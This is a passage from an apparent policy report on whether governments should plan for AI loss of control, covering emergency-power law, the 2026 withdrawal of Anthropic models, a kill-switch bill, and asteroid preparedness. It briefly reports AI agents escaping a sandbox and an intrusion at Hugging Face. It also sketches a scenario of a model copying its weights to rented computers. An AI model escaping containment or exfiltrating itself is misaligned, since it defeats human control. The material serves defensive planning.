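The argument for waiting remains strong when a plan needs new legal powers. Officials can name a lead agency, collect contacts and run exercises without restricting anyone. But an order to disconnect a data center would affect its owner and all its customers, most of whom would have done nothing wrong. If the law does not already allow such an order, ministers would have to ask the legislature for the power and justify it to people who think the threat is imaginary.

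## The case that planning invites abuse of emergency powers

A plan for loss of control would tell officials which companies to contact, which computers to shut down and which laws to cite. A government could misuse such a plan even if the danger is real. This objection draws on research into what governments do once they treat something as an emergency. It gained an example in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

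### How an issue becomes a security threat

Securitization means presenting an issue as an existential threat to justify measures outside normal politics. International relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with standing, often a political leader, claims that a threat endangers something that has to survive, such as the state, and asks an audience, such as voters or a parliament, to accept extraordinary measures. Securitization succeeds only if the audience agrees. The threat may be real or imaginary, because the theory is about what leaders can do once people accept the claim.

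Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where opponents can question a policy and reverse it. They observed that when a threat persists, institutions grow up around it and nobody has to argue each time that it is urgent. In the Netherlands, for example, mentioning the dikes is enough to establish urgency. A standing plan for AI could have the same effect if ministers cited it to justify later restrictions. But the Dutch example is also fairly reassuring, because elected water boards manage many of the country's flood defenses, and the permanent sense of urgency has not put those defenses beyond democratic control.

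Writers on AI have mostly applied the theory to competition between countries. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to rally local officials, companies and the public behind its plans for the technology. In 2024, Gideon Futerman, who researches existential risk, made a related criticism of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Futerman objected that the series encourages a race with China by treating AI as an American national security issue. He argued that treating it as a threat to all of humanity would give countries more reason to cooperate.

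Neither source is about emergency plans, but both show that a government can call AI a security issue without becoming more cautious about it. Officials with the power to seize a dangerous model might keep it for their own use.

### What existing law allows

Britain and the United States already have broad emergency laws, all of them older than today's AI systems.

| Law | What it permits | Who can end it |
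|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (UK) | Temporary regulations that can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, including requisitioning or destroying property | Regulations lapse after 30 days, or within 7 days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them; both houses can also vote to cancel them |
| National Emergencies Act 1976 (US) | A presidential declaration that activates emergency powers in other laws | The president, or Congress by a joint resolution that the president can veto; lapses after a year unless the president renews it |
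| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) 1977 (US) | Blocking transactions and freezing property in which foreigners have an interest | Same as the National Emergencies Act |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act 1934 (US) | Closing or taking over radio stations in a national emergency, and wire networks in a war or threat of war | The president; the power over wire networks ends within six months of the war or threat, or earlier if Congress chooses |

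The British act would fit a severe loss of control fairly well. It covers serious damage to human welfare, which can mean deaths or disruption to communications, transport, health services, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. Ministers can act once an emergency is about to happen, but only if the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate.

The regulations must also be proportionate. They cannot ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act or create offenses that carry more than three months in prison, and courts can strike them down. Ministers did not use these powers even for Covid-19, relying instead on public health law and a new Coronavirus Act. The government is now reviewing the 2004 act. The Cabinet Office says it has asked the public for views, intends to identify "targeted changes" and will report in March 2027. The review could consider whether the act lets ministers make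 a data center disconnect a customer.

American law puts fewer limits on the president. The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, and a declaration expires after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. Presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades. In 2019, Congress voted twice to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities to override him.

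The more specific American powers do not fit loss of control very well. To use IEEPA, the president must find that a threat comes at least in substantial part from abroad, which would be hard to argue if a model had escaped from a laboratory in California and was still running on American computers. Courts may also read the act narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in February 2026 when it ruled that the act does not authorize tariffs. Section 706 lets the president close wire networks only during a war or the threat of one, and it is unclear whether the 1934 law covers data centers. A president facing an escaped AI system might stretch these laws, and judges might hesitate to intervene until the crisis had passed.

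### What happens when emergencies are easy to declare

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018), by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, compares emergency rules across countries: who can declare an emergency and on what grounds, who has to approve it, and what extra powers the government gains, such as suspending rights. About nine in ten constitutions have explicit emergency provisions.

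*Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018) found that governments declared emergencies more often in countries where the constitution made it easy to do so.

In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt compared how countries fared in natural disasters. After adjusting for the severity of each disaster, they found that more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. They had not expected this, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to increase their own power. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

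These results do not prove that emergency powers cause deaths, because countries with weak institutions might both give their leaders strong powers and handle earthquakes badly. The studies also measure constitutions, while the British and American powers in the table come from ordinary laws. Still, the results cast serious doubt on the idea that giving a government more power necessarily improves its response. They also suggest that planners should consider how easily officials can activate a plan and how much power they gain by doing so.

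### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government took two leading AI models off the market without declaring an emergency. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use Mythos 5, a model with advanced hacking abilities, or Fable 5, the version it had just released to the public. The rule applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

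Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. It said the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic showed the underlying Amazon research to Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Moussouris said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

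*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the models could reportedly find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. It concludes that the government's stated fear of foreign military intelligence services using the models had a factual basis. But the firm could find no precedent for using that fear to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

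The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and related regulations. Until then, the Commerce Department had consistently held that using software remotely, without receiving its underlying code or technology, was not an export. Mayer Brown points to three published opinions from 2009 to 2014 that companies had relied on. It also points to a pending bill that would give the department power over remote access, a bill that would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

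The department relaxed the controls in stages. On June 26 it allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for and report security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on how it would release current and future models. The department reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

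### Abuse of power or lack of a plan?

There are good reasons to see the episode as a warning about government power. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department, which had labeled the company a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, and notes that officials could end the speculation by explaining the threat publicly. No public evidence settles whether Anthropic was singled out.

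The settlement's terms also went well beyond the reported jailbreak by covering models that did not yet exist. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* concludes that the Commerce Department "strong-armed" Anthropic into changing its safety protocols. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order also pressured other developers. On the day the controls on Mythos 5 eased, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and reportedly did not get approval for a broad launch until July 8.

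Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, did little to dispel this impression at a congressional hearing in July. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said they did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The executive order issued ten days before the letter had promised a voluntary system for sharing models with the government, but Kessler told lawmakers that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it.

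The same facts also suggest that officials were improvising, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues. Their order about foreigners cut off Americans as well. It also cut off allied governments, many of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, and barred foreign employees who might have helped repair the safeguards. Only a week earlier, a presidential memorandum had directed that no supplier should be able to disable AI that the US military depends on. An agency with a plan would probably have asked how Anthropic could comply before sending the letter, and might have started with a narrower request to block the technique.

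The episode shows both dangers, but it is not a reason to refuse to plan. The government had no public plan for withdrawing a model, and it withdrew two anyway. A plan might have spared hospitals, companies and allies an abrupt loss of service. If officials did mean to punish Anthropic, though, a plan would not have prevented it, because they could have used a well-organized procedure for that too.

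The dispute is also an imperfect test of emergency powers. It concerned possible misuse rather than loss of control, because the models were not acting on their own. Because the department used export law, the president did not have to declare an emergency, tell Congress which powers the declaration activated, or renew it after a year. If officials can get the same result under ordinary law, limits on emergency declarations will not restrain them much.

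Securitization theory explains only part of what happened. Just Security quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, who blamed "ridiculous fear mongering" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of models for dangers including loss of control. In LeCun's view, Anthropic had helped create the climate in which the government could act against it. But in the theory, as Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describe it, leaders persuade an audience to accept extraordinary measures, while the Commerce Department sent a private letter and did not try to persuade anyone.

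### How AI companies are preparing for a crackdown

AI companies expect the government to go further after a disaster. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, October 9) that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack, perhaps one that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

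The planners assume that Democrats would then move quickly to shut AI down, but they also expect an inexperienced Congress to struggle and worry about the effect on an economy that depends heavily on AI investment. They prepare mainly by educating members of Congress. According to Curi, executives see no chance of regulation passing now but want to shape the laws that politicians will pursue after the first disaster. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company runs preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

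The report relies largely on unnamed insiders, so it is better evidence of what executives fear than of what Congress would do. Still, it weakens the case for not planning emergency powers. If governments have no plan of their own when a disaster happens, hurried legislators may start from proposals written by the companies they are trying to control. Those proposals could be too weak, or could give officials broad powers that also suit the largest developers.

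Fear of a crackdown could also make an emergency harder to manage. A company that expects officials to shut down its products may not report that an agent has escaped until it is certain. Companies would have more reason to report early if they knew what officials could order and how to challenge those orders.

### Can a plan limit the powers it uses?

Supporters of planning can reply that a plan is the best place to limit emergency powers, because legislators would set the limits in advance, when opponents have time to object. In securitization theory's terms, this keeps the issue in normal politics. Lawfare adds that improvised responses risk political overreach. After an earlier version of Mythos showed how well AI could hack, Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, suggested making developers prove that models are safe before release, as drug companies must.

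The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representatives Lieu and Moran proposed in July, shows how hard it is to write such limits. It would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of CISA, order a large developer to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". The order would have to be proportionate, and the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, then report to Congress. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

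The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Under this timetable, Anthropic would have had an answer by June 19, which was 11 days before the Commerce Department lifted its controls. The protection is fairly weak, because the order would stay in force in the meantime and the secretary's failure to answer would count as a refusal. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders.

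A sunset clause would fix that omission, but its value depends on who must act to extend the power. In the United States, the president alone can renew an emergency each year, while in Britain emergency regulations lapse within days unless both houses of Parliament approve them. *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, proposes a stricter version requiring a larger legislative majority for each extension. South Africa's constitution has a somewhat similar rule. The president can declare an emergency for up to 21 days, a simple majority of the National Assembly can extend it the first time, and later extensions need 60 percent.

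This approach would suit AI well because officials could disconnect a system at once, but the legislature would have to approve any long shutdown. It also deals with the problem Bjørnskov and Voigt identified, because an emergency would become harder to continue over time. The approach would protect people less if only the government and the developer could examine the AI system, since legislators would have to take their word that the danger remained. An independent testing body that reported directly to the legislature would help.

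Published criteria would let outsiders judge whether officials had a valid reason to act. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the federal framework for early access to models was still unpublished in mid-October, so it offered no such check. Even public criteria can be too broad or too narrow. The Kill Switch bill's definition of loss of control includes a model pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could cover a coding agent that deletes the wrong files. But the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so OpenAI could argue that the intrusion at Hugging Face was exempt.

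Developers could evade very precise criteria. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns that they can stay below a threshold based on computing power, or make a model more capable afterwards without crossing it. It recommends combining such a threshold with tests for dangerous abilities and incident reports, and letting officials update the criteria. Allowing updates is sensible, but officials could also change the criteria to cover a company they disliked. Requiring them to publish each change before applying it, except in an actual emergency, would make this harder.

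The largest weakness in the reply is that limits on a new power do not restrict existing ones. If Congress passed the Kill Switch bill with a strict sunset clause, the Commerce Department could still send another private letter under export law. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It therefore wants disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override to apply whichever legal authority the government uses. A plan that met this standard would leave the government with less unchecked power than it had in June 2026, while one that only added a shutdown power would leave it with more.

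## Whether the gap comes from neglect or from judgement

Most emergency plans leave out AI loss of control, and the remedy depends on the reason. Officials may never have thought of it, or they may have known about it without assigning anyone to prepare. They may have judged it too unlikely, or they may have secret plans. Each explanation would leave different evidence in official documents.

| Explanation | What the public record would look like | What would help |
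|---|---|---|
| Failure of imagination | No official document describes an AI system acting outside anyone's control | Regular work on inventing and testing scenarios |
| Organizational neglect | Some officials describe the danger, but nobody has to prepare for it | A lead body with a deadline |
| Considered judgment | Officials give a likelihood, or reasons for leaving the risk out | Publishing the reasons and the evidence that would change them |
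| Secrecy | Officials avoid the subject, then respond to an incident as if they had rehearsed | Sharing the plan with the companies that would carry it out |

Organizational neglect fits the British record best. The American record is more mixed, and some older European risk lists may simply reflect a lack of imagination.

### What the 9/11 Commission meant by imagination

In *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of its 2004 report on the September 11 attacks, the 9/11 Commission blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and considered the failure of imagination the most important.

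Yet several officials had imagined terrorists using an aircraft as a weapon. In 1998 Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism adviser, ran an exercise in which terrorists filled a business jet with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to approve rules for using force. There was no procedure for asking him, and the exercise ended without a clear solution. In 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a suicide hijacking among their scenarios but judged it unlikely. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea because they thought it was unrealistic and would distract from their main subject, a war in Korea.

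What the government lacked was a habit of following such ideas through, so the commission proposed "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". It described four steps that intelligence agencies had developed after Pearl Harbor:

1. Work out how a surprise attack might happen.
2. Identify the signs that someone is preparing one.
3. Collect information about those signs.
4. Build defenses, or at least arrange an earlier warning.

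The agencies had not applied these steps to hijacked aircraft. The commission believed that if they had, they would soon have noticed that the terrorists needed someone who could fly a large jet, and could have watched for suspicious flight students. In August 2001 top CIA officials received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", about a man arrested after behaving suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school. The briefing had no effect on warnings, because nobody had decided in advance that such an arrest would matter.

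Planners could apply the same steps to AI. They might start with a model that copies itself to rented computers. To do this, the model would have to pass identity checks and move a very large file of weights, so planners would watch for forged identity documents and unexplained transfers of that size. Officials would need cloud companies to report these signs, and could ask for stricter checks. The October key practices cover some of this work for developers, but no public government plan goes through all four steps.

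A lack of imagination could explain the Norwegian and Swiss risk lists, which planners wrote before ChatGPT. It does not explain the gap in China, where TC260 published a scenario in 2024, or in Britain, where Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that many experts take the possibility of losing control seriously. Even so, officials have shown little imagination in the commission's fuller sense. They have named the danger but have not publicly worked out what responders would see or do.

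### Known to some officials, assigned to none

In their 2004 book *Predictable Surprises*, the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins define a predictable surprise as an event that catches an organization off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it. They counted the September 11 attacks as one. Bazerman writes in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* that such failures usually have cognitive, organizational and political causes, and that fixing only one kind leaves the others in place.

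The cognitive causes include undue optimism and reluctance to pay to prevent something nobody has yet experienced. The organizational cause is often that several agencies each hold part of the information and none has the specific job of preventing the disaster. In politics, leaders get little credit for averting a disaster the public never knew about, and industries that would bear the cost of prevention can delay action by calling for more study.

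Parker and Stern's *Blindsided?* (2002) used a similar division to examine why the September 11 attacks surprised so many American policymakers. It looked at the policymakers' psychology, the workings of government agencies and the competition for a place on the political agenda. The study was preliminary because much of the evidence was not yet public. *Preventable Catastrophe?* (2009) applied the same three explanations to Hurricane Katrina.

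Hurricane Katrina shows that a good scenario can achieve little without follow-through. *Why We Under-Prepare for Hazards* recounts that planners in New Orleans had held an exercise in which a hurricane breached the levees and flooded 87 percent of the city. In 2004, Hurricane Ivan forced real evacuations that revealed many of the same weaknesses. When Katrina hit the next year, governments still lacked the resources to cope, and there were few organized efforts to help people who had no means of leaving.

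Britain's science department had loss-of-control scenarios in its own risk register, while the national register treated AI as a chronic risk. Jarvis told Parliament that the government keeps the national register under review so that it contains the most appropriate scenarios for emergency preparation. He did not say whether anyone had proposed adding the science department's scenarios to it.

The gap may also exist because loss of control falls between two existing categories, malicious threats and accidents. The 9/11 Commission found a similar problem with terrorism before 2001, when the United States responded by putting individuals on trial or punishing hostile governments, and al Qaeda fitted neither approach. The commission also found that agencies sometimes make a mission manageable by "defining away the hardest part of their job", as an agency would if it planned only for AI systems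 it could switch off.

Britain's register tends to follow events and political attention. Officials added digital resilience failure two years after the CrowdStrike outage. Defence Online reports that they also added interference in the democratic process, a week after ministers announced new protections against it. The 2026 edition appeared two days before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, so the absence of loss of control from it doesn't show how officials judged that incident.

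The government moved faster once the summer's incidents were public. By late September, Narayan wanted countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Two weeks later, he told Parliament that the government would establish a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents, and that it could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

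Bazerman's account predicts this pattern, in which a danger stays in one department's files until an incident makes it vivid. But sensible officials who had judged the risk low would also have changed course after July. The timing is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than the lack of a lead department is.

### Whether voters reward preparation

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested one of the political causes with election data. It combined records of votes, disaster damage and federal spending for the 3,141 counties of the United States across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, leaving out Alaska where the state did not report votes by county. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief, about 16 times the $195 million a year it spent on preparedness.

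They measured how a county's vote changed as disaster spending there changed, adjusting for national trends and the county's previous vote. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points. Extra preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. Relief won votes only when the money went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, and not when it went to collective needs, such as clearing debris.

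The preparedness spending nevertheless seems to have worked. Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising it by 1 percent over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the following cycle by about 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million or so in spending saved about $49 million, or $7.37 for each dollar. Because flood defenses and similar projects last longer than four years, Healy and Malhotra also added the later savings. After allowing for interest and wear, they valued a dollar of preparedness at about $15.

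Given the study's margin of error, the saving in one cycle could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average over everything the government funded. If officials had already chosen the most urgent projects, the next dollar would probably save less.

Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters give politicians a reason to spend too little on preparedness, but other researchers are more hopeful. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports that Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino found that people opposed such spending mainly because they lacked information about its advantages or misunderstood them. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* draws on a 2022 study and argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparing. If that is right, politicians may neglect preparation partly because they misread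 voters.

None of these studies covers AI, and the savings from flood control cannot be applied to a loss-of-control plan. The incentive probably does apply, because a minister who prepared for an AI emergency that never came would have little to show voters at an election. But a few officials can draft a plan for so little money that most voters would never notice. Voters' indifference therefore explains a shortage of equipment and new laws better than it explains the lack of a plan.

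### Signs of a considered judgment

If officials had weighed the risk and rejected it, some document should give a score or a reason. The closest example is the 2024 US assessment. In it, Willis and colleagues found no compelling evidence that AI could disempower humanity within 30 years, but that was not why they left out response and recovery.

Britain has published no such judgment about loss of control. A low likelihood alone would not exclude it from the register. Officials publicly decided to treat AI as a chronic risk, but that decision concerned how to analyze AI and did not settle how likely a loss of control might be. Jarvis did not tell Parliament that officials had considered the scenarios and found them too improbable, although ministers often leave such reasoning out of written answers.

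A considered judgment can also be a bad one. The FAA's analysts doubted that al Qaeda would attempt a suicide hijacking because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. They assumed that al Qaeda wanted to bargain, and the CIA never wrote an analysis of possible hijackings that might have tested the assumption. An official who dismissed loss of control because staff can always switch a model off would be making a similar assumption. If the official published that reason, engineers could check it.

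### Could the plans be secret?

Secrecy is the hardest explanation to rule out, because outsiders cannot tell a classified plan from a missing one. The UK Government, for example, publishes only an external version of its full risk assessment.

But British ministers have not treated the subject itself as secret. Jarvis volunteered that the science department had loss-of-control scenarios. The October promise to establish a specialist capability also suggests that the government did not already have an adequate one. In the United States, the two companies contained the July intrusion themselves, and the federal government issued advice on such incidents three months later. That does not look like a rehearsed response, though a secret plan might exist for a much worse incident.

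Secrecy could keep a loss-of-control plan from people who need to read it. Before the 2001 attacks, many generals and admirals did not have the clearance to read papers on al Qaeda that the Pentagon circulated. Such a plan would depend on engineers at AI developers and data centers, who are even less likely to have clearance. They would need to see at least the parts they were supposed to carry out.

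### The problem of hindsight

Histories of missed warnings can make any neglected threat look like the next disaster. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor, pointed out that a signal becomes clear only after the event. According to History News Network, she found that plenty of evidence had also supported the wrong interpretations. Clarke similarly told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory when the government was receiving tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about terrorism.

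People also remember the threats that officials missed better than the ones they were right to ignore. Suppose officials dismiss 200 proposed threats and two of them later happen. Investigators will write long reports about those two, and nobody will write about the other 198. Someone who read only the reports would think officials were usually wrong to dismiss a threat, when they had been right 99 percent of the time. So expert warnings about loss of control, and the lack of government plans for it, do not by themselves show neglect.

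Bazerman reserves the term "predictable surprise" for cases where the details are unclear but there is "little uncertainty that a large disaster awaits". He thought climate change qualified because scientists broadly agreed about it. Experts agree far less about a full loss of control, so the term fits that case less clearly.

Smaller incidents come closer to meeting his test. In September 2026 OpenAI said its agents had escaped from a sandbox again, and it paused training for a second time, Fortune reported. Another break-in would surprise few people who follow AI. Even without knowing the date or the target, officials could predict confusion if the next victim were a hospital and none of them knew whose job it was to help.

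## What planning for asteroids and solar storms shows

No modern country has lost a city to an asteroid or had to run a power grid through a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859, but the United States has emergency procedures for both. These procedures are a fair test of whether governments can usefully plan for disasters they have never suffered. In early 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4 tested part of the system. Astronomers and officials detected the threat, announced it and later ruled it out, largely as planned. Preparations for an actual impact are much less developed. AI loss of control is also a harder problem, because asteroids and solar storms follow known physics and do not react to the people watching them.

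### Who acts when astronomers find a threat

A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose path brings it close to Earth's orbit. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023) updates the first comprehensive US strategy, published in 2018. The 2023 strategy's six goals include finding these objects, deflecting them and rehearsing emergency procedures.

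The National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) recommends that NASA lead on tracking the object and on any space mission, FEMA on the response on the ground, and the State Department on talking to other countries. The national security adviser would coordinate the three agencies.

Once NASA has checked its early estimates, its administrator notifies a fixed list of offices by email and telephone, starting with the National Security Council. NASA reviews the list every year. The agency does not need White House approval before alerting other agencies, which could matter if an impact were only hours away. Staff also have a template for the notice and prepared answers to likely questions.

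Thresholds determine when each kind of work starts. The first three in the table are international and come from the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018), and the last is American.

| Action | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments | Over 1% | Over 10 meters | Any |
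| Start planning on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 meters | Within 20 years |
| Start planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 meters | Within 50 years |
| Consider a US mission to deflect or break up the object | Over 10% | Depends on likely damage | Within 50 years |

The advisory group of space agencies chose 1 percent as a compromise between alarming people too easily and warning them too late. It set a low minimum size for ground planning because the asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 injured about 1,600 people even though it was only about 18 meters wide.

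A US deflection mission would also have to be feasible and much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. The impact would have to be likely either to kill about 100 or more people in the United States whom evacuation could not save, or to cost the country more than the mission, which the council estimated at $400 million to $800 million. Waiting for better data would also have to substantially reduce the mission's chance of success.

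That last condition is a good answer to the argument for waiting for more evidence. Officials keep observing while delay does little harm, and act once further delay would start to reduce their options. None of the public documents on AI contains a similar rule.

### The 2024 exercise

NASA and FEMA have rehearsed responses to asteroid threats together since 2013. About 95 people attended their fifth exercise, held in Laurel, Maryland, and online on April 2 and 3, 2024. They came from US agencies, the United Nations, and the European and British space agencies, among others.

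NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* describes an imaginary asteroid with a 72 percent chance of hitting Earth on July 12, 2038. It was most likely 100 to 320 meters wide, but could have been as small as 60 meters or as large as 800. The possible impact points ran from the South Pacific across North America and the Mediterranean to Saudi Arabia. An impact might affect nobody or 20 million people. The asteroid had moved too close to the Sun for telescopes to see, so astronomers could learn nothing more for seven months.

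On the second day, the participants presented three options to senior leaders. The government could wait for more telescope observations, immediately start work on a spacecraft to fly past the asteroid for $200 million to $400 million, or build one that would stay beside it for $800 million to $1 billion. Many participants wanted better information quickly but doubted that anyone would pay for it until the danger was more certain. Officials seeking money to prepare for loss of control would probably have the same trouble.

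The report lists 13 gaps. Nobody had settled how governments would choose a space mission. Engineers had tested only one way of deflecting an asteroid, and only once, when NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into a harmless asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit. *Tabletop Exercise Illuminates Gaps in Responding to Theoretical Asteroid Threats* (2024) reports that Lindley Johnson, NASA's former planetary defense officer, thought the largest gap was that astronomers have not found all the asteroids. By the council's 2023 figures, they had found about 95 percent of those wider than a kilometer but fewer than 8 percent of those wider than 50 meters. Asteroids that size could destroy a city.

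Eleven years of exercises had not produced a specific disaster management plan for an asteroid impact. Participants thought officials could adapt plans made for more common emergencies.

Exercises make it harder to forget what is missing. The previous one, in 2022, had found 11 gaps, and NASA's report lists what had happened to each since. For example, a space telescope for finding asteroids was on track to launch in 2027, but the strategy for dealing with misinformation had not improved. In the feedback forms, 91 percent of respondents said they left better prepared, which is encouraging, but progress on the gaps is better evidence of preparedness.

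### How the system handled 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. Automatic systems soon identified a possible impact with Earth on December 22, 2032. The asteroid was between 40 and 90 meters wide, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, and could have severely damaged a local area.

By January 27 the chance of an impact had reached 1.2 percent, above the warning threshold. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (2025), a worldwide group of observatories and orbit specialists, sent a formal notice to the UN's space office to pass on to member states. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group met on February 5, when the chance was 1.6 percent, and decided to keep monitoring the asteroid. The network's steering committee agreed to send another notice if the chance passed 10 percent, according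 to its *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee*.

The chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1 percent on February 18, 2025, and fell to 0.28 percent two days later, Sky at Night Magazine reported. By February 23 it was 0.004 percent, and the next day the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear.

An asteroid's estimated chance of hitting Earth normally rises before suddenly falling. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 1 million kilometers long, with Earth somewhere on it. Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide, so if every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1.3 percent. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometers and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 percent. If the next observations leave Earth off the line, the chance drops to almost nothing. Officials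 who understood this could treat the rising number as a reason to keep observing the asteroid rather than a sign that it was getting more dangerous.

The network also helped astronomers get the observations they needed. By mid-February the asteroid was so faint that astronomers could see it only with large telescopes. In *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026), Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues explain that observers shared their schedules to avoid duplicating work, but kept enough overlap to check one another's measurements. Three centers in the United States and Europe calculated the chance of impact.

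The closest earlier case was the asteroid Apophis, which in late 2004 briefly had an almost 3 percent chance of hitting Earth. That alert ended within days, when astronomers found the asteroid in old images. Micheli and colleagues consider the planetary defense community much more structured and better prepared now.

A small chance remained that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled out that impact and any impact on Earth in the next 100 years, according to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026). The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group planned presentations for a UN session that same month on the lessons from 2024 YR4, and agreed to join another exercise in Montreal in May 2027.

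NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) calls the episode an invaluable test of its science and notification processes. That is fair, because officials knew when to issue a warning, whom to send it to and when to withdraw it. But nobody had to launch a spacecraft or evacuate a city, so the episode provides little evidence of whether those parts of the system would work.

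### Solar storms

On September 1, 1859, the British astronomer Richard Carrington saw a bright flare on the Sun. A cloud of magnetized gas reached Earth about 17 hours later and disturbed its magnetic field, which sent electric currents through telegraph wires. Some operators got shocks, and others could send messages with their batteries disconnected. A storm that strong could now black out large regions and disrupt satellites and GPS. In March 1989 a weaker one shut down Quebec's power grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without electricity for roughly nine hours.

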